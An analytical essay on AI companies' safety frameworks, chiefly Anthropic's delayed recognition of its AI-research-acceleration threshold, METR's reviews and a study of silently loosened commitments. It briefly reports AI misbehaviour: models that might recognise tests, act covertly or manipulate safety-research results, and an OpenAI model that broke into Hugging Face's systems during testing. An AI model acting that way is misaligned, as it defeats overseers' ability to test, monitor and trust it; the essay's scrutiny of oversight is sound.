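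The remaining dates are also late relative to the hazard. In the Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target for comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development is January 1, 2027. Its broadest security goal, completing a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, is not due until July 1. This delay is mostly implementation lag, since the company has already decided what to do.

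### Risk Reports

Anthropic also introduced the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the capabilities of its models, the safeguards in use and the remaining risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report and any Roadmap goals the company missed.

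The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that other safeguards would probably limit the harm from undiscovered problems. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities might change suddenly with scale. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors, although Claude is itself one of the models whose alignment is in question.

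A reader can follow an argument like this and disagree with a particular step, which was impossible when a company only announced that a model had stayed below a threshold. The reader still depends on Anthropic for most of the evidence, so the policy provides for external review. Outside experts see an almost unredacted report and publish their own assessment, ideally within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since version 3.2, the Trust must approve them and can request a review itself.

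Otherwise, a review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require a review, although it was running pilots. Mowshowitz noted that by October METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was questioning the reports' methodology.

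Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version of its report. It also changed which employees see the unredacted report. Anthropic used to share it with all staff who had regular clearance, but now has to share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but fewer will be able to notice a breach if fewer see the full report.

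The same version allows a report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, that information could be seven months old when the next one appears. At the sixfold pace, training methods would have improved by a factor of about 2.8 in that time. To cover the gap, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

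The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a report is good enough and whether development can continue. They need explicit approval from the board and the Trust when the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

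## A threshold recognised late: AI that speeds up AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a capability threshold in its RSP for AI that speeds up AI research. The policy focuses on this field partly because faster AI research could bring on the other dangers very quickly. It would also leave less time to revise the rules. Anthropic and the testing organisation METR had both been trying to measure how close the company was to the threshold, so this case directly tests recognition lag.

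### The changing definition

Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher and one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It revised the definition in April and July 2026, so the wording in force that November was four months old.

Under that wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which two things must be true:

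1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

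Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but it only has to find it plausible that AI is a substantial cause.

### What it takes to double progress

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled when the developer makes that gain in one year.

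If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Doubling overall progress therefore requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

The researchers themselves must speed up by even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without seeing METR's confidential evidence. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so in Cotra's simple model the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

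√(*L* × *C*)

where *L* is the researchers' labour and *C* is the computing power for experiments. With *C* unchanged, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour, and even doubling it takes four times. Cotra settled on roughly tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

The tenfold figure depends on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, and Cotra called it very uncertain. But whenever researchers are only one of several inputs, AI must make them much more than twice as fast before overall progress doubles. The definition therefore builds in some delay before the speed-up is recognised. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but version 3.4 contains none for AI research.

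If the pace of AI progress doubles, the six months that can pass between Risk Reports will bring as much progress as a year did before.

### From a staff survey to 1.97

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6.

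METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR prepared a second version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, and reached the same conclusion.

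METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It urged Anthropic to improve the survey and look for early signs of faster progress, before it shows up in finished models.

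Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, did use leading indicators. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

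METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measure of AI progress.

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15, the date the August report covered, posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that by then, a week after the threshold's current wording took effect, the models had already crossed it. METR described the threshold as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by that date.

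The August report was therefore defensible, but its public version understated how close the call was. Anthropic had handled similar doubt differently in 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution after ambiguous tests of biological knowledge.

The review also came out about twelve weeks after the August report, later than the RSP's ideal of 30 days, although METR was doing a much larger study at the same time.

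### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

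The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
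| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its recent improvement look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. All the figures are for well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well they apply to more complex work.

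METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Ho and colleagues' method took two to three months to detect a simulated doubling of this kind. At Anthropic, a year of data showed that progress had sped up but not whether it had doubled, because the confidence interval extends well above and below 2. Showing that a rate has reached a particular value takes more data than showing that it has changed. A developer will therefore tend to recognise a threshold defined as an exact multiple long after crossing it, unless it acts before it is certain.

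Outsiders without METR's access had even less chance of noticing in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's released models could instead be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models rules out that explanation. He also notes that Anthropic had published lower estimates of the speed-up in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models: at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model.

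METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included forecasts of future models' performance. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

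There is a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same. But this also makes the evidence for this threshold more sensitive as the danger grows. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let public officials check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

The measurements may also get less reliable. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

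### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. A company doing this in the United States has to file a registration statement describing the risks to investors, who can sue over material misstatements. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared the passages on AI research in the three documents.

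In the October 26 filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. It also said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

On November 2, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that the company had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

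In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The amendment kept the admission about past acceleration but dropped the statement about current models.

In a system card dated November 9, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model it had released. It wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. As Zinner notes, both documents can be right, because the system card concerns a single model and the other document concerns the direction of the company's research.

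Basing the decision on expectations was sensible. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind that progress is finished and the models exist. Any Maine urchin divers who judged the stock by their income had a similar problem.

Whether the determination came late depends on when the doubling began. If Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, the company took nearly four months to announce it, long enough at double speed for almost eight months of progress at the old rate. If its models still fell short in November, the determination came early, as a warning should. METR's central estimate of the speedup in October was already about twofold, and Cotra read the evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed. On those judgements, Anthropic was at best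 on time. METR's range of uncertainty is wide enough that the determination may still have been early, and only Anthropic and METR have seen the evidence that might narrow it.

The November 2 admission is firmer evidence of recognition lag, because Anthropic, which has the best data on its own progress, reported in a document for investors that it had missed an acceleration while it was happening. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its RSP page, where the latest entry was the August report.

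### What the policy required next

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its work. Under the RSP, the company plans to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models;
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
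- make its own search for jailbreaks more effective than its outside bug bounties;
- report on all of this in Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic had already finished the jailbreak work, but the logging was not due until January 1, 2027, more than seven weeks after it announced the determination. In the meantime, it was warning investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude took over more of the company's work. It had reached the threshold slightly sooner than it had called plausible in the Roadmap.

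Its recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could use its models or stolen copies of them to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into its models, by accident or on purpose. Anthropic warns that AI systems might be doing much of the safety research by this stage, so a developer has to consider whether those systems have manipulated the results.

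Anthropic did not disclose which future models its determination covered, how much acceleration it expected or when. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. The determination concerned models Anthropic had not yet released, and the company said its newest released model fell short of the threshold, so it is unclear when the RSP's rules on external review of "highly capable" models start to apply. The competitor clauses cover models that Anthropic is about to develop, but they require a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are similarly careful.

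The RSP used to include a promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so recognising a threshold a few months late could have meant months of work that should not have gone ahead. Late recognition matters less under the current policy because it mainly delays reports and reviews.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's critics published a joint protest, the MisAnthropic Statement, on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, led the effort. According to the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build AI that builds more capable successors (recursively self-improving AI) while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control.

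*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants faster AI development. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's safety branding is misleading without agreeing on what the company should do instead.

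On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it had pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI.

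The record of this threshold partly supports the critics. Anthropic kept speeding up its research while it was unsure whether it had crossed its own warning line, and no rule required it to wait. But METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data, and much of what outsiders know about the acceleration comes from that access.

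Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long defended what the company calls a race to the top, in which a safety-focused developer at the frontier raises standards for everyone. On November 30, when he announced a delay to the company's next model, he wrote that pausing AI development entirely would be unrealistic and undesirable but that the field had to slow down. He asked lawmakers to limit recursive self-improvement, while the protesters want it banned. Both want a legal restriction that would bind every developer, but they disagree about whether Anthropic should keep doing this research until one exists.

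## How twelve developers revise their frameworks

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, as they pledged to do around the 2024 AI Seoul Summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers have compared the frameworks by scoring all twelve as they stood on one date and by tracing how individual promises change between versions.

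### Scores against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework could earn between 0 and 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully the company committed to the practice, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

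Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve could have scored much higher by copying from one another's frameworks.

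No company scored above 10% on testing for kinds of risk it had not already listed. This was one of the weakest areas, and it bears directly on recognition lag. A framework with this gap may work well for biological weapons or hacking and still miss a danger nobody expected, much as Maine's lobster rules dealt with overfishing but not with warming water.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They also deliberately set a demanding standard, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

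Scores like these go out of date quickly. The researchers scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. By July 2026, six of the twelve companies had replaced the version they were scored on. A score of 20% also doesn't show whether a framework is getting stronger or weaker.

### Tracing 710 commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures the revisions to the twelve companies' frameworks. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the frameworks, including files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. He also collected everything the companies had published to explain their revisions.

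Only seven of the twelve companies had issued more than one labelled version of their frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA still had their first versions, which dated from February 2025 or earlier. At the sixfold yearly pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, training methods improved about seventeenfold between February 2025 and September 2026. None of these five companies builds the most capable models, so their old frameworks matter less than a leading developer's would.

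For the other seven companies, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. For each one, Zhu checked the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu recorded new commitments as additions. The comparison produced 710 entries.

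A change was material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Rewording did not count. For each material change, Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post:

- The change was *announced* if the reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
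- It was *partially announced* if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not how it had changed.
- It was *silent* if the account did not identify it at all.

With *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* silent, the two rates are

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

A silent revision is a material change that a company does not identify in its own account of what changed. The strict rate also includes changes that the company identifies only vaguely.

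### Anthropic's rewrite, change by change

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 illustrates the method. The company made the change largely because it no longer thought one company could meet the old standards alone. Zhu found 69 commitments in version 2.2. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened four, and left nine without a material change. It also added 26, for a total of 86 material changes.

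Anthropic announced 28 of these changes. For example, it had promised to pause the training of certain powerful models until its ASL-3 security was in place. It explained in its blog post that it was giving up this kind of unilateral promise, so readers would know this one had been dropped.

It partially announced another 31 changes. For example, version 2.2 called for a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and version 3.0 replaced this trigger with regular Risk Reports. The post gave the new schedule but did not mention the trigger's removal.

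Anthropic did not announce the remaining 27 changes. It had promised to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but dropped this promise without saying so. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and the post never connected the two.

The strict rate is therefore (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31%. Anthropic's account was the longest in the study, at about 14,000 words, but most of it explained why the company had changed its approach. That is useful, but it doesn't tell readers which promises the company had dropped.

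Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found all five material changes marked. On the strict reading, the accompanying written summaries alone would have left two of those changes undisclosed.

### Three loosened commitments for each strengthened one

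The table gives Zhu's counts in order of date. "Loosened" covers commitments that a company weakened, removed or relocated.

| Revision | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
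| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed. These accounts left out 64% of material changes on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, while longer accounts did little better than short ones, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of either pattern.

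Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, companies loosened 230, or 75%. That figure leaves out the 173 additions. If every addition counted as a tightening, the loosened share of all material changes would be just under half. Counting them that way would be too generous to the companies, because a new commitment can be as weak as "we may", and a third of the additions come from Meta. But the 75% overstates the loosening, because Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

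Companies were also less open about loosening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of loosened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies mention the subject of a loosened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they are less likely to make the direction of the change clear.

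Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate of silence rose from 60% for the three revisions before that date to 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

### How far to trust the coding

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of its author. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, coded them first under Zhu's instructions. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually, accepted the rest after a spot check, and later re-examined 249 on which repeat runs had disagreed. The same model did the repeat runs and a blind re-coding of the disputed entries, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. All three models could make the same mistakes, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study.

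On that sample, the two other models' coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. Agreement was much lower on whether a company had announced a change, and fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial. They changed the totals only slightly. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu's coding.

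The lenient rate is less reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mainly because many changes moved from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates were also lower when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, at 49% for the strict rate and 20% for the lenient rate.

The counts also give dropping a promise to stop training the same weight as dropping a minor reporting duty. Zhu has no figures for other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

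### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Under the old framework, OpenAI would not release a model it rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new one, it can release a model with High capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model at the next level, Critical, also needs such safeguards during development.

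Zhu counted 30 commitments that OpenAI loosened and two that it strengthened, the most lopsided result in the study. Yet AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written by a critic of the company, called the new version clearly better than the old one, citing its more sensible structure and its serious treatment of the risk from misaligned models inside the company. The critic still thought it inadequate, because OpenAI said little about how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Zhu's method measures only the commitments, and a framework can become a better plan even as its commitments weaken.

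The revision also introduced a competitor clause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
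2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic's three clauses about competitors can only add to its obligations, whereas OpenAI's clause can reduce them. The first condition on OpenAI's clause is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI would compare the risk it adds with a total that the careless rival has already raised. Suppose the rival's release creates 10 units of risk, and five other developers with the same clause relax their safeguards in turn, each adding 1 unit. No developer increases the total by more than a tenth, but together they raise it by half. The third condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that level is low if the rival has hardly any.

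The clause's best feature is that OpenAI must acknowledge any change, so outsiders would at least know that it had used the clause. The changelog is less clear. OpenAI described the clause there as clarifying its focus on marginal risk and outlining how it would maintain responsible safeguards. Zhu counted this as an announcement, which seems generous, because a reader might not guess that OpenAI had allowed itself to lower its safeguards.

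Other changes did not appear in the changelog. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. It now promises only to work with third parties when it decides that a release warrants it.

### A framework overtaken by its own threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year and said it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

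On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. The post still linked to the April 2025 framework, and Zhu's collection contains no later version. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but apparently did not do so in time. At the sixfold pace, training methods had improved about twelvefold since the last revision.

The old text had also put much of its emphasis on the wrong stage. Earlier that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical, so the framework's strictest requirement for development did not apply, although High models already needed general security controls. OpenAI had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools.

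OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for the company's research systems and a new monitoring system for training and evaluation runs that involve tools. The monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anyone who judged the company's safeguards from the framework alone that August would have underestimated them.

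OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. In it, OpenAI promises a yearly assessment of the document and a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update. But when OpenAI (2026) introduced this document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind's missing number

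Like Anthropic's framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached it if someone had used it, or could use it, to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024 (for example, twice as fast). Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, from September 2025. That version dropped the example and the dates, and a model now reaches the threshold if someone *has* used it to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates".

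Each of these edits makes it harder to say when a model has crossed the threshold. Without a number, two people can disagree on whether the same acceleration is substantial. The baseline can also move if the dates aren't fixed. If progress speeds up by 25% a year and a developer always compares it with the year before, the developer will never see a doubling, although the pace doubles in just over three years. Google DeepMind also removed "could", which changed the threshold from what a model might do to what it has done.

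Dropping the number deprives outsiders of the means to argue that the company has crossed the threshold, and it does not make the threshold any easier to measure. There is some case for dropping it, since METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not establish whether progress there had doubled.

Stelling and colleagues list other changes in version 3.0. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It changed a commitment to update its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe, to a statement that it may do so. It also began to let comparisons with competitors' risks inform its release decisions. Zhu judged that the company's announcement clearly identified three of the seven strengthened commitments but none of the 17 loosened ones.

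Google DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1 in April 2026, went the other way, strengthening ten commitments, loosening six and adding eleven. The company published an itemised changelog, and the strict rate fell to 48%, the lowest of the eight. On the strict reading, all six loosened commitments were still silent, compared with two of the ten strengthened ones. Version 3.1 shows that a large developer can tighten its framework under competition, though one such revision is not enough to establish a trend.

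### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta was not to release a model that posed a "high" risk. The April 2026 replacement allows release if Meta has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta stated the change plainly in its changelog. OpenAI had made much the same change a year earlier. If the safeguards work, the public is no worse off, but the rule now depends on tests of the safeguards as well as of the model. Meta also added 57 commitments, far more than any other company added in a single revision.

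Meta was less open in March 2025, when it put a new text online under the old version number. Readers who had downloaded the framework a few weeks earlier would have had no reason to check it again. The earlier text covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones, but the new text covered only models that exceed them. Meta also changed the trigger for withholding a model.

Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, but since February 2026 it has promised one at least every twelve months. At the sixfold annual pace, the gap that can open between reviews grew from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 6. In its changelog, Microsoft refers to "adjusting" the schedule to match its legal obligations but doesn't mention that reviews would be less frequent. The changelog lists only six items for 21 material changes, and Microsoft had the highest rates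 of silent changes in the study.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, also gave up a schedule. It had aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards, based on how people use each system and whom it affects.

xAI has revised its framework four times since February 2025, more often than any company except Anthropic, and has never published an account of what it changed. In its first drafts it committed itself to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August 2025 it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. In June 2026 it dropped a rule that a model must lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty. That was a lax standard, but xAI replaced it with a general promise to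 apply acceptance criteria, which nobody outside can check.

xAI's removal of specific capability thresholds from its draft framework is more troubling because of its timing. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August xAI published its final framework without those thresholds. A company may reasonably change a draft, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. But xAI gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

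### Lag, learning or competition

A company may loosen a commitment because it has fallen behind on its promises, because it has learned that a rule was poor, or because a rival has made the rule a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's first revision had elements of the first two, since the company had missed a testing deadline and concluded that the deadline encouraged rushed tests. Zhu's data show which way a commitment moved and whether the company disclosed it, but not why it moved, and Zhu is careful not to infer a motive from silence. A changelog may omit a change because the people writing it think in broad themes and overlook details, or because they are keener to describe what they have added.

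The three-to-one ratio is still informative because companies that were only correcting mistakes would have strengthened about as many commitments as they loosened, if their first attempts had been too strict about as often as too lax. Those attempts may have been too strict on the whole, as the first recombinant DNA guidelines were. The NIH relaxed those guidelines as evidence grew that the research was safer than people had feared. But AI developers loosened their commitments in years when their own tests found models becoming more dangerous. OpenAI reached its highest cybersecurity threshold, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help someone make a biological weapon. Companies may well have learned that particular safeguards or tests did not work, but they can hardly have learned that the overall hazard was smaller than they had thought.

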